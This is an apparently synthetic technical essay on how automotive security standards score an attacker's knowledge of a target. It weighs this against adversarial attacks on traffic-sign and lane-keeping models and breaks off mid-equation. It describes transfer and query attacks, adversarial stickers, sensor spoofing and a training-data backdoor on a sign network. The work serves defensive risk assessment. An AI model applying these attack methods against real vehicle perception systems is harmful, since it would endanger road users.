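# Rating an attacker's knowledge of the target when attacks on machine learning work without it

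## How feasibility schemes score what an attacker knows

Attack feasibility is a rating of how easy an attack on a product would be to carry out. Engineers use it in security risk assessment, where they weigh it alongside the harm the attack would do. The main reference for road vehicles is ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 cybersecurity standard, and the main reference for products such as smart cards and operating systems is the Common Criteria, an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate security. Both include a method in which an analyst adds up points for the effort an attack requires. The more undisclosed design information an attacker needs, the more points the analyst adds and the lower the feasibility rating.

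Attacks on machine-learning models put this practice in doubt. Suppose a car's front camera feeds a neural network that recognises traffic signs, and the carmaker keeps the network secret. The carmaker's analyst assumes that nobody can compute a sticker that makes the network misread a stop sign without its weights, the numbers that training produces. Only a few employees have access to the weights, so the analyst adds 11 points, which lowers the attack's feasibility rating from high to medium or low. But the attacker has downloaded a public sign-recognition model, computed a sticker that fools it, and put the sticker on a roadside stop sign. If the sticker also fools the car, the attacker did not need the weights, and the analyst has added 11 points for effort that the attack did not require.

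An analyst could keep the points for knowledge of the target, arguing that secrecy makes attacks harder. Alternatively, the analyst could drop them and treat everything about the model as public, or find the easiest attack that works and score only what that attack needs. The choice depends partly on evidence about attacks and partly on arithmetic, because in many cases the points cannot change the rating.

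### The attack-potential method

Feasibility ratings are part of what the car industry calls threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) describe the steps in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*. The analyst lists what in the vehicle has value, works out how someone could compromise it, and rates the resulting harm on four levels from negligible to severe. The analyst then identifies attack paths, which are sequences of steps by which an attacker can bring about a given harm, and rates the feasibility of each path as high, medium, low or very low. Paths that take less effort rate higher. The harm and feasibility ratings together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The result has legal weight because, as Breier and Hou (2026) point out in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, UN Regulation No. 155 makes a vehicle-level risk assessment a condition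 for type approval.

The standard leaves the choice of rating method open. Its Annex G contains three examples. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, stress that these are recommendations, though they think a company that set them aside without a good reason would have a weak case. The most detailed example scores attack potential, meaning the effort that an attack demands. It descends from the evaluation manual of the Common Criteria and has five factors, for which Breier and Hou reproduce these values:

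| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0; up to 1 week 1; up to 1 month 4; up to 6 months 17; more than 6 months 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item or component | public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
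| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

The analyst adds the five numbers. A sum of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) gives the same points and bands.

Elapsed time covers everything from finding a weakness to using it. Window of opportunity scores how much access to the target the attack needs and how hard that access is to get. Expertise is general skill that an attacker can carry from one product to the next. Knowledge of the item is information about the specific product under attack, so of these last two factors, only it can earn points for the maker's secrecy. For example, being able to compute a deceptive sticker for any neural network to hand is expertise, while having the weights of a particular carmaker's network is knowledge of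 the item.

The numbers are conventions. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows them to be adjusted for the technology at hand. Some steps between values are large. In the automotive table, an attack that takes four weeks scores 4 for time and one that takes five weeks scores 17, which is enough by itself to put the attack path in the medium band. The Common Criteria table rises more gradually, with 7 points for up to two months, 10 for up to three and 13 for up to four.

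Most threats have more than one attack path. For that case ISO/SAE 21434 contains an example rule: the threat takes the rating of its most feasible path. Breier and Hou write it as

φ(t) = max φ(P), taken over all paths P that realise the threat t,

where φ is the feasibility rating. Suppose the carmaker's analyst lists two paths to the misread stop sign. One goes through stolen weights and totals 21 points, which is low. The other goes through a public model and totals 8, which is high. The threat then rates high, and the points for secrecy on the stolen-weights path have no influence on the risk value. They regain it if the analyst leaves the public-model path off the list, or if that path turns out not to work. Much of the disagreement about secret models therefore concerns which paths belong on the list.

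### Four levels of knowledge

ISO/SAE 21434 took its four knowledge levels from the Common Criteria, kept their scores of 0, 3, 7 and 11 points, and renamed the upper two from "sensitive" and "critical" to "confidential" and "strictly confidential". According to Abouelnaga and Jakobs, EVITA, an earlier research project on secure in-vehicle networks, had already scored public, restricted, sensitive and critical information at those values.

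Each level describes who has access to the information. The third column below condenses the Common Criteria definitions, and the last column applies them to the sign-recognising camera.

| ISO/SAE 21434 (Common Criteria) | Points | Who has the information | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (public) | 0 | Anyone, for instance through the internet | The network's architecture, if the maker took it from a published paper |
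| Restricted (restricted) | 3 | The developer, and other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement | Preprocessing steps that the maker agreed with the camera supplier |
| Confidential (sensitive) | 7 | Particular teams inside the developer | Training data and detection thresholds, open to the perception team |
| Strictly confidential (critical) | 11 | A few individuals with a strict need to know | The final weights, open to a handful of engineers |

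The architecture is the number and type of layers in the network and how they connect. Preprocessing is what happens to the camera image before it reaches the network, such as cropping and scaling. A detection threshold is the confidence below which the system ignores the network's detections. None of these belongs to a fixed level. For example, a maker that deploys an open model unchanged has public weights but may still restrict knowledge of its thresholds to one team. A maker with a novel architecture may guard it more closely than the training images.

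If an attack needs several kinds of information, the evaluator scores only the most closely guarded kind. An attack that needs both the public architecture and the confidential training data therefore scores 7 points. The Common Criteria manual also permits values between the levels. In its example, a developer has altered a publicly available design, and the evaluator picks a number between 0 and 3 according to how much the changes matter. A sign recogniser adapted from a public network is a close parallel, at least in its architecture.

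The other two examples in Annex G contain no knowledge factor. One borrows the exploitability formula of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack vector, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges the attacker must already have, and U for whether a user has to take part. A higher E means a more feasible attack. The remaining example rates feasibility by the attack vector alone, with high for attacks over a network, medium for attacks from an adjacent network, low for local attacks and very low for physical ones. A maker that uses either approach cannot claim points for keeping its model secret. An attacker with stolen weights and an attacker with a public model receive the same rating if they reach the car in the same way and the other CVSS terms are the same.

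HEAVENS, a Swedish vehicle-security model that many companies use in place of the attack-potential table, does score knowledge. According to Röttgermann and colleagues, it drops elapsed time and grades each of the remaining four factors from 0 to 3. The bands are narrow, with a sum of 0 or 1 rated critical, 2 or 3 high, 4 to 6 medium, and 7 to 9 low. An attack that requires the best-kept secrets scores 3 for knowledge, which lowers its rating by at least one band unless the rating is already low. In the ISO/SAE 21434 table, the top band is 14 points wide, so points for knowledge can leave the rating unchanged.

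### When the points change a rating

Let r be the total of the other four factors and k the points for knowledge. The rating depends on r + k. Secrecy makes a difference only if r alone falls in one band and r + k in another, so the same secret can be decisive for one attack path and irrelevant for the next. Working through the bands gives the following ratings:

| Total of the other four factors | Public (+0) | Restricted (+3) | Confidential (+7) | Strictly confidential (+11) |
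|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | high | high | high | high |
| 3–6 | high | high | high | medium |
| 7–8 | high | high | medium | medium |
| 9–10 | high | high | medium | low |
| 11–12 | high | medium | medium | low |
| 13 | high | medium | low | low |
| 14–16 | medium | medium | low | very low |
| 17 | medium | low | low | very low |
| 18–19 | medium | low | very low | very low |
| 20–21 | low | low | very low | very low |
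| 22–24 | low | very low | very low | very low |
| 25 or more | very low | very low | very low | very low |

Restricted information moves a path out of the high band only if the other factors total 11 to 13, and confidential information does so if they total 7 to 13. With strictly confidential information, the path stays high only if the other factors total 2 or less, which is rare. Proficient skill alone adds 3 points, so a layman must be able to finish the attack within a week, with standard equipment and at least easy access.

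The easier an attack is in other respects, the more secret the information about the target has to be to change the rating. A proficient attacker with a laptop who needs a few days and easy access to the car scores 1 for time, 3 for expertise, 1 for access and 0 for equipment, for a total of 5. If the maker classifies the model as confidential, that adds 7 points, and the total of 12 still rates as high. Only classifying it as strictly confidential lowers the rating to medium. An expert with the same laptop who needs three weeks and has unlimited access scores 10 on those four factors, so classifying the model as confidential is enough to lower the rating to medium.

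*Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) gives an example of an attack path with three steps, which take 14 days, 7 days and 1 day. The hardest step needs an expert. All three use standard equipment and unlimited access, and two need restricted information. Each step has a high feasibility rating, and so does the path. On the point values of Annex G, the path scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise and 3 for knowledge. The total is 13, the highest score that still rates high. If the information had been confidential, the total would have been 17 and the rating medium.

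The Common Criteria divide the same range more finely. A sum of 0 to 9 means that an attacker with "basic" potential suffices, and 10 to 13 means "enhanced-basic", while the automotive bands merge the two into high. Adding 7 points for a secret to an easy attack that scores 5 would raise the grade in a smart-card evaluation but would not change the rating of a car component.

Two versions of one attack, scored side by side, show how much a rating can depend on the knowledge factor. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026), the attacker has access to a vehicle's internal network and falsifies a single sensor value, the car's sideways position in its lane. The target is a simulated lane-keeping system rather than a camera model, but the contrast is the same. One attacker has the maker's design data, including the equations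 of the vehicle's motion and the parameters of the filter that estimates its position. The other has none of this, but records normal network traffic and fits a statistical model to it. Both push the car 1.25 metres off its intended line, more than the 0.9 metres needed to leave the lane, and both trigger the intrusion detectors at close to their normal false-alarm rate.

| Factor | With design data | From recorded traffic |
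|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
| Specialist expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Sum and rating | 21, low | 8, high |

The gap is 13 points, and knowledge accounts for 7 of them. Removing only those 7 brings the first attack to 14, which is medium by a single point. The other 6 points, which bring the rating to high, come from the shorter time and lower skill, both of which ud din and Ahmed assigned by judgement. An analyst who thought that fitting the statistical model took an expert a month would also put the second attack at 14. The example shows that an attack can succeed without design data, but it shows less clearly how far the knowledge factor alone distorted the rating.

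A changed feasibility rating may not change whether the maker has to act, because that depends on the risk value derived from it. In the example risk matrix that Unger and colleagues reproduce, severe harm gives a risk value of 5, 4, 3 or 2 as feasibility falls from high to very low, and major harm gives 4, 3, 2 or 1. Breier and Hou report that organisations commonly act on values of 3 and above. By that threshold, if the harm is severe and the path would rate high without the secret, secrecy alone cannot remove the need to act. Such a path has at most 13 points from the other factors, and strictly confidential information adds 11, for a total of at most 24. That is still low feasibility, with a risk value of 3. For major harm, low feasibility gives a risk value of 2, so secrecy can remove the need to act. A path that would otherwise rate high drops to low if the information is strictly confidential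 and the other factors total 9 to 13, or if it is confidential and they total exactly 13.

### Attacks with and without knowledge of the model

Research on attacking machine-learning models describes what an attacker knows in terms that do not exactly match the four levels. The target model is the model the attacker wants to mislead. An adversarial example is an input, such as the stop sign with its sticker, that has been altered to make a model give a wrong output. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of inputs the target handled correctly before the attack that it gets wrong afterwards.

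In AI 100-2, its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target, above all its architecture and parameters, and can calculate which change to the input will push the output toward an error. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the target but may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. For instance, the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data similar to the training data.

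Black-box attackers have two main methods. In a transfer attack, they build the attack on a surrogate model, which they fully control and use in place of the target, and then try the result on the target. The public sign-recognition model in the carmaker's case is a surrogate. In a query attack, they send inputs to the target, observe its outputs and adjust the input until it works. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) divides query attacks by what the target returns. In a score-based attack the attacker sees a confidence for each possible answer, and in a decision-based attack only the final answer. Some attackers combine the two methods by training their surrogate on the target's answers to queries.

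NIST's classes describe how much an attacker knows, whereas the knowledge factor rates how closely the maker guards what the attacker needs. White-box therefore does not translate to strictly confidential, although black-box does mostly translate to public. A white-box attack on a network with published weights scores 0. A gray-box attack that needs only the architecture scores 0 if the architecture comes from a paper and possibly 11 if it exists only in the maker's files.

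Transfer attacks make the white-box label even harder to apply. The attacker has full knowledge of the surrogate and none of the target, so the same calculation is white-box with respect to one model and black-box with respect to the other. The feasibility rating counts only knowledge of the target. An analyst who finds a white-box method in the literature and adds 11 points for it has scored only the case where the attacker runs the method on the target's own weights. Such methods are common in the literature because, as NIST explains, researchers study white-box attacks, despite their strong assumptions, to test a system against the worst case. A maker's own test team will do the same, since it has the weights, but this doesn't show that an attacker on the road would need them.

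Some risk methods for machine learning divide an attacker's knowledge into several kinds. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing adversarial threats, has separate entries for knowledge of the training data, of surrogate data and of the model, and maps each type of attack to the ones it requires. Entries like these let an analyst record that an attack needs data for a surrogate but nothing from inside the target, which a single level from public to strictly confidential cannot show.

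An attack that scores zero points for knowledge can still have a high total score. The Common Criteria manual says that the factors can substitute for one another to varying degrees, and directs evaluators to the less expensive combination. An attacker without the weights may have to spend extra weeks on a better surrogate, which adds points for elapsed time, or may need long access to a car to query it, which adds points for window of opportunity. A difficult window adds 10 points, nearly as many as knowledge of the most closely guarded information.

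## The case for giving points for secrecy

Supporters of giving points for secrecy argue that a feasibility rating estimates how much work an attacker has to do. If an attack requires a file that only five engineers can open, obtaining the file is part of that work, even if the maker was unwise to rely on its secrecy. European laboratories already score smart cards on this basis. The guidance they use, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), describes the aim as expressing the "total effort" that a successful attack takes. Security engineers commonly advise that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows its whole design and lacks only the keys. An analyst who adds 11 points because a sign-recognition network is secret seems to ignore that advice, but supporters reply that it is meant for designers, not for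 analysts estimating an attacker's work.

### Obtaining a secret takes work

An attacker who needs a carmaker's model weights might bribe an engineer, break into a training server or extract them from a car. The analyst cannot know which method the attacker would use, so cannot easily estimate the time, skills and tools it would take. The knowledge factor replaces that estimate with a score that is higher the more closely the carmaker guards the information.

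Without the knowledge factor, two different attacks can receive the same rating. Suppose an expert needs three weeks, a laptop and easy access to the car for either of two attacks, one computed on a public model and the other on the carmaker's own weights. The other four factors total 11 in both cases, so both attacks are rated high. Adding 11 points for strictly confidential information raises the second attack's total to 22, which changes its rating to low. A carmaker deciding which attack to defend against first would want to see that difference. The theft should be counted only once, so an analyst who has already scored the break-in as a separate step, with its own time and expertise, has no reason to add 11 points for the weights.

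Supporters also argue that attackers who know more succeed more often and sooner. With the weights, an attacker can try thousands of stickers on a computer and take only the best one to the road. An attacker with a surrogate model usually succeeds less often, because the target may not make the same mistakes. If each attempt has an independent probability p of fooling the car, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, which is just over one if p is 0.9 and five if p is 0.2. Each failure takes time and risks discovery. Real attempts are not independent, because a sticker that fails once will probably fail again on the same network, and this makes the surrogate attacker's position worse.

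*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, gives an idea of how much damage an attacker with the weights can do. The team, from the car supplier ZF, Germany's federal cybersecurity office and the testing company TÜViT, trained a standard network, ResNet-18, to classify German traffic signs. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, a white-box method that alters an image step by step. Accuracy fell to about 21 percent, compared with about 79 percent in simulated heavy rain. The attack changed image files rather than real signs. The team also did not run a comparison without the weights, so the test leaves open how much of the damage secrecy would prevent.

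More knowledge also doesn't always save time. In their lane-keeping example, ud din and Ahmed gave more points for time to the attacker with design data than to the attacker without it.

### How smart-card evaluators score protected information

A third argument for the points is that an outside auditor can check them by verifying the maker's account of who has access to a file. The smart-card guidance shows what such a check involves.

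Under its rules, the level of a piece of information depends on how well the developer protects it, because better protection makes it harder for an attacker to obtain. The label on the document makes no difference. A weights file marked "strictly confidential" would earn few points if it sat on a drive open to the whole company. The guidance also splits the top level of the Common Criteria in two, and scores finding an attack separately from repeating it on another card:

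| Level | Protection the developer must have in place | Points for finding | Points for repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | None: anyone can easily get the information, or any customer receives it without further safeguards | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted | Control inside the developer; non-disclosure agreements with other organisations | 2 | 2 |
| Sensitive | Access for particular teams only; evaluated secure IT systems; a specific contract with any outsider who needs the information | 4 | 3 |
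| Critical | Access on a strict need-to-know basis; highly secure IT and premises, with layers that detect and prevent attacks | 6 | 5 |
| Critical+ | Access for a few individuals, each under a personal undertaking; no sharing outside the developer without consulting the certification body | 9 | no value |

The guidance gives 9 points for critical+ information, more than the 7 it gives for needing multiple experts or several kinds of custom-built equipment.

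A developer that claims the sensitive level or above needs a site audit to show that its security measures are sufficient. "Developer" includes every organisation involved in development and production, such as a subcontractor that makes the masks for chip manufacture. Evaluators also distinguish between handing over information, which the developer can then no longer control, and giving someone access to it under the developer's control. For a car camera, the audit would have to cover the supplier that trains the network and any partner that keeps a copy of the weights. The evaluators must justify their scores, and the developer can challenge them before the certification body makes the final decision.

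These rules are still in use. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, builds on the same version of the guidance in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which it prepared for the EU's certification scheme.

The car industry has no equivalent routine. Wooderson (2025), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, writes that other industries have adopted independent evaluation for products such as smart cards, digital tachographs and smart meters. The commonly cited drawbacks he lists include slowness, expense and the need to control the disclosure of intellectual property. If a carmaker's analyst enters "strictly confidential" for the weights, the 11 points may rest only on the company's word. Supporters can fairly answer that this is a reason to introduce audits rather than to drop the points.

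A harder problem is that the top level suits chip designs better than weights. According to the Joint Interpretation Library, a modern chip design consists of huge databases that only sophisticated custom tools can interpret. Extracting anything useful takes so long that the developer would probably notice, even if an insider helped. Neural-network weights are much easier to steal. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which fit in a file of less than 50 megabytes, and anyone with common software can run the network. An engineer with access could copy the file in seconds. A maker can limit how many people have that access, but it cannot rely on a theft taking long enough to be noticed.

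### Why the points suit chips and keys

One common attack on a smart card disturbs the chip, for instance with a laser, as it checks a password or uses a key. The attacker has to know where to aim and when to fire. Both depend on the particular chip, so the layout of a competitor's product does not reveal them. The attacker must get the information from the developer or work it out by reverse engineering, both of which take effort.

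Cryptographic keys are an even clearer case. The key from one card does not open another card that has its own key, and an almost correct key is as useless as a random one. According to the guidance, an attack that takes a week is pointless if each card holds an individual key and the operator deactivates it within days of a reported loss, but even an attack that takes a year may be worthwhile if the cards hold a key for the whole system.

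The weights of a sign recogniser are like the system-wide key, because every car of the same model and software version runs the same network. A thief who obtains them once can use them against the whole fleet or pass them on. This does not refute the effort argument, since the first theft may still be hard, but that difficulty protects many more cars at once, and they all lose the protection if one theft succeeds.

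Scoring secrecy in this way assumes that the attack needs the secret. The guidance limits the factor to information that matters for finding or exploiting a weakness. With chips and keys, evaluators seldom have reason to doubt that the secret matters, because nothing can replace it. With neural networks, an attacker can often work from another network instead. Two companies that train sign recognisers teach them to tell the same signs apart, often from similar images, and a sticker computed on one network may also fool the other.

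The assumption is more plausible for attacks that exploit a peculiarity of one product. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on vehicle cameras and on the processing between lens and network. One attack hides information in an image and works only with a specific image signal processor, the component that turns raw sensor data into a picture. An attacker who needed the processor's internal settings for this would be in much the same position as one who needs a chip layout. Yet Kühr and colleagues class this attack as black-box and give it no points for knowledge. An attack can depend on a detail specific to one product without the attacker having to get that detail from the maker.

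### Ratings of attacks on vehicle perception

Published risk assessments differ on whether to score secrecy when rating attacks on vehicle perception, the systems that interpret a car's sensor data.

Kühr and colleagues give secrecy the most weight. They rated 35 papers on camera attacks with the attack-potential method of ISO/SAE 21434. They left out elapsed time and used the attacker's distance as the window of opportunity. They scored knowledge from each paper's threat model, giving 0 points for black-box, 5 for gray-box and 11 for white-box. Among the physical-world attacks, all five in the high-risk group are black-box, and those in the low-risk group are white-box.

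One of the high-risk attacks uses a projector to cast an image on an object in the camera's view. It needs an expert (6 points), specialised equipment (4) and a position within 10 metres (1). The total of 11 makes the feasibility high, and because the harm is severe, the risk value is 5. If the researchers who devised the attack had worked with the target's weights, the total would have been 22, the feasibility low and the risk value 3.

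A high score for knowledge in this survey therefore reflects how the researchers set up their experiment, not whether the attack would have failed with a surrogate. The scheme also leaves out elapsed time, which makes the distortion worse because extra weeks spent on a surrogate add no points.

Ghosh (2024), in *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, scores knowledge separately for each attack. Putting tape on a traffic sign takes a layman less than a day with public knowledge, unlimited opportunity and no special equipment, so it scores 0 on every factor. A malware attack on the object-classification code requires restricted information, which adds 3 points. Its total is 18, which is rated medium.

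Ghosh then proposes a sixth factor for the robustness of the network, which adds more points the better the network handles unusual and adversarial inputs. Knowledge scores 3 in each of three examples with this factor. One is a printed-poster attack on speed-limit signs, using several methods that in their basic form need the target's weights. Leaving out the points for knowledge, the poster attack scores 11 on the standard's five factors. It would rate high if the information were public, medium with Ghosh's 3 points, and low with the 11 points that Kühr and colleagues give for white-box knowledge. Ghosh presents the values as examples, and not all the ratings follow from them. A lens-flare attack with 34 points is rated medium, although the dissertation's own bands put anything from 25 points at very low.

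In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) assign each threat a level instead of points and give a brief reason. For example, a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network see an empty road gets medium feasibility because the attacker "needs physical proximity". They do not mention the secrecy of the model in any of their reasons. Alagarswamy and colleagues also leave secrecy out. To choose a system to test, they graded how easily attacks apply to ten driving functions, based on whether the attack scales, whether others have demonstrated it and what access it requires. They graded attacks on a traffic-sign assistant as simple.

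| Assessment | Attack | Points for knowledge | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kühr and colleagues | Image projected onto an object | 0 | High |
| Ghosh | Tape on a traffic sign | 0 | High |
| Ghosh | Malware in the classification code | 3 | Medium |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | Sticker on a vehicle | not scored | Medium |
| Alagarswamy and colleagues | Attacks on a traffic-sign assistant | not scored | "Simple" |

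### What current standards contain

No known standard or draft has guidance for raters on scoring an attacker's knowledge of a machine-learning model. Alagarswamy and colleagues include ISO/SAE 21434 itself among the standards without specific guidelines for AI-based systems. ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles, covers the weaknesses of neural networks. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data.

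The European draft prEN 18282, which covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, was open for public comment until 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards institute. The summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists measures against adversarial examples, manipulated training data and attacks on confidentiality, along with criteria for judging technical solutions, but does not mention points for what an attacker knows. No such rule is known from ISO/IEC 27090, a guidance document on security threats to AI systems, either. But summaries rarely include scoring tables, so a rater with access to the full texts should check them.

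The gap matters most for ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a companion to ISO/SAE 21434 that was still a draft in July 2026 (DIN, *Road vehicles*, 2026). It introduces "targeted attack feasibility", which GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) describes as the rating expected after security controls are in place. The concept appears in an annex and is not mandatory. Wooderson says it should help customers and suppliers agree on how strong the controls need to be.

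A carmaker could use the rating to ask for a camera on which sticker attacks have low feasibility. If such an attack scores 11 points without the knowledge factor, the supplier could meet the target by restricting the weights to a few engineers, which brings the total to 22. The network would still misread the same stickers. The carmaker gets the protection it asked for only if attackers need the weights. If a public model works just as well for them, the rating improves without making the attack any harder.

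## The case for rating model knowledge as public

A carmaker could close this loophole by scoring the knowledge factor at 0 for every attack on the camera's network, and adding points only when the supplier shows that attackers need the secret. Supporters of this default accept that some secrets protect a product, but they worry that analysts can rarely tell in advance which ones. They also worry that wrongly relying on a secret leaves a dangerous attack untreated for as long as the cars are on the road.

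### Kerckhoffs's principle

The default comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second required a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy got hold of it, so that only the key had to be secret. An army can quickly switch to a new key if the old one leaks, but if it relies on a secret design, a leak forces it to replace the whole system.

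Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They wrote the guide because researchers kept proposing defences against adversarial examples that others soon broke. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even from an attacker with only black-box access. Some defences, for example, hide a network's gradients, which a white-box attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. This makes adversarial examples harder to find by one method but does not remove them, and an attacker who knows about the defence may be able to recover the gradients by querying the model.

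Cryptographers keep keys secret, and Carlini and colleagues allow secrets of that kind under two conditions. The defender should be able to replace the secret easily after a leak, and an attacker who queries the system should learn nothing about it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover the vector.

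A sign recogniser's weights do badly by this standard. To replace them, the maker has to train a new network, test it and update every car. The new network may still misread signs with the same stickers, since it has learned the same task from much the same images. Each of the network's outputs also reveals something about its behaviour, although experiments are needed to find out how much an attacker can learn that way.

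Kerckhoffs's warning against relying on secrecy applies to analysts as well as designers, although those who want secrecy to lower the feasibility rating regard it as advice for designers only. Carmakers use these ratings to decide what to protect. If a carmaker doesn't harden the network because its secrecy lowered the rating, the car's safety depends on that secret.

Carlini and colleagues point out that a model that withstands white-box attackers will also withstand black-box attackers, but that the reverse does not follow. A similar argument applies to attack-potential points. Let r₀ be the lowest total on the other four factors for an attacker who starts with full knowledge of the target, and r₁ the lowest total for an attacker who has only public information. The informed attacker can ignore the extra knowledge, so r₀ ≤ r₁. An attacker who first has to obtain the secret scores at least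 r₀ plus the points for knowledge. A rating based on r₀ can therefore overstate the risk but never understate it, provided the analyst has found the informed attacker's lowest-scoring attack, while a rating that includes points for secrecy can be wrong in either direction.

### No credit without evidence

Breier and Hou offer a rule for when an analyst should depart from a score of 0, which Kerckhoffs's principle does not specify. They sum it up as "Obscurity is not rated as resistance". They score knowledge of the item as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs information that the maker controls and that nobody can recover from a donor unit. A donor unit is a unit of the same product that the attacker buys and studies without a time limit. Proof that the maker guards its files closely earns no points by itself.

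The rule comes from a method for rating hardware attacks on car electronics, such as measuring a chip's power consumption to recover a key, or disturbing its voltage so that it skips a password check. An analyst who rates such an attack as having very low feasibility is claiming that the chip strongly resists it, even if nobody has checked. Breier and Hou therefore give no credit for resistance until there is evidence, and they ask for better evidence when more is at stake. If severe harm is confined to the car under attack and nobody has published a comparable attack, a summary of the supplier's evaluation is enough. If the attack yields something that also works on other cars, or defeats a check on which other protections depend, they ask for results that the assessment team can review from tests on production-like hardware.

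A description of the countermeasures earns no credit in either case. One example is a cipher with a parity check that was meant to catch faults but failed against lasers, which typically flip several neighbouring bits at once.

The default need not keep ratings high permanently. In a worked example, Breier and Hou consider a power-analysis attack on a security module that holds keys unique to each car. Without evidence, the attack scores 1 point for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for equipment. The total of 8 gives high feasibility and a risk value of 5. Once the supplier provides an evaluation that covers the module as configured, they allow 17 points for time and 6 for expertise. The total rises to 27, feasibility falls to very low and the risk value falls to 2. Knowledge scores 0 in both versions, so the lower rating reflects how hard the module is to attack and gives the maker no credit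 for keeping the design secret.

### From hardware to models

Breier and Hou did not write this rule for attacks on a model's inputs. They discuss neural-network parameters as something a hardware attacker might steal, and they say that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation of feasibility. A deceptive sticker is more like sensor spoofing than like disturbing a chip.

Breier had also studied attacks on models earlier, without using such a default. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, planted a backdoor in a traffic-sign network by tampering with half of its training images, which cut its accuracy from 94 to 6 percent. They recorded the attacker's knowledge as a number of steps, here ten, and concluded that steps, time and computing resources could not be combined into a single value for effort. Applying the 2026 rule to models is therefore an extension, and its merit depends on the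 reasons for it.

One reason is that units of a product are alike. Breier and Hou give an attacker who has a donor unit an unlimited window of opportunity for anything identical across units. This reasoning applies well to a network that a whole fleet shares. An attacker who buys one camera has the network that the victim's car runs, even if they never read out its weights.

Another reason is that knowledge of an attack spreads. Breier and Hou rate a known attack by the effort of someone who repeats it, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, long enough for procedures and shared secrets to spread. Smart-card evaluators similarly expect the first attacker to write a script that contains whatever they had to learn. The Joint Interpretation Library says it "would be unusual" for a repeat attack to need sensitive or critical information. ISO/SAE 21434 has no separate score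 for repeating an attack.

Stickers may be even easier to pass on. Suppose an insider uses the carmaker's weights to compute a sticker that reliably hides stop signs, and posts the image online. Anyone can print it in an afternoon without special skill, equipment or knowledge of the network, so the total for using it is close to 0. An analyst who gave the attack 11 points for knowledge would have rated only the insider. The parallel with chips is imperfect, because a carmaker can retrain the network and send out an update that may make the sticker useless. The Joint Interpretation Library also describes full sharing as a worst case, since rival criminal groups might keep an attack to themselves.

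The extension is less well supported on whether attackers need the secret at all. Breier and Hou could score knowledge as public throughout their reference ratings because outsiders had already carried out the hardware attacks without confidential information. The record for camera attacks is mixed. Kühr and colleagues rated one attack that places stickers on a small part of an object. It requires multiple experts (8 points), standard equipment (0) and a position within 10 metres (1), and the researchers who devised it assumed white-box knowledge (11). The total is 20, which means low feasibility and a risk value of 2. If knowledge were rated public by default, the total would be 9, feasibility would be high and the risk value would be 4, enough for many organisations to act.

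A rating of 2 or 4 could be more accurate, depending on whether the stickers would work if the attacker computed them on another network. Until someone tests that, the analyst can rely on the default assumption.

### The same attack with and without design data

The lane-keeping experiment by ud din and Ahmed is more informative on this point because it tested two versions of one attack against the same target. They simulated a 380-kilogram electric vehicle travelling at 20 kilometres per hour. Every millisecond, its sensors report how fast it is turning, its heading and its sideways distance from the centre of the lane. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines measurements with a model of the car's motion, estimates the true position, and a controller steers by that estimate. The attacker sits between the position sensor and the controller and can replace only the position reading. The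 network does not authenticate messages, and an attacker can decode them using public specifications or databases compiled by others through reverse engineering.

The attacker without design data records normal driving and fits a time-series model to it by least squares:

y(k) = Σ a(i) · y(k−i) + Σ b(i) · x(k−i) + c + e(k), with i running from 1 to 40

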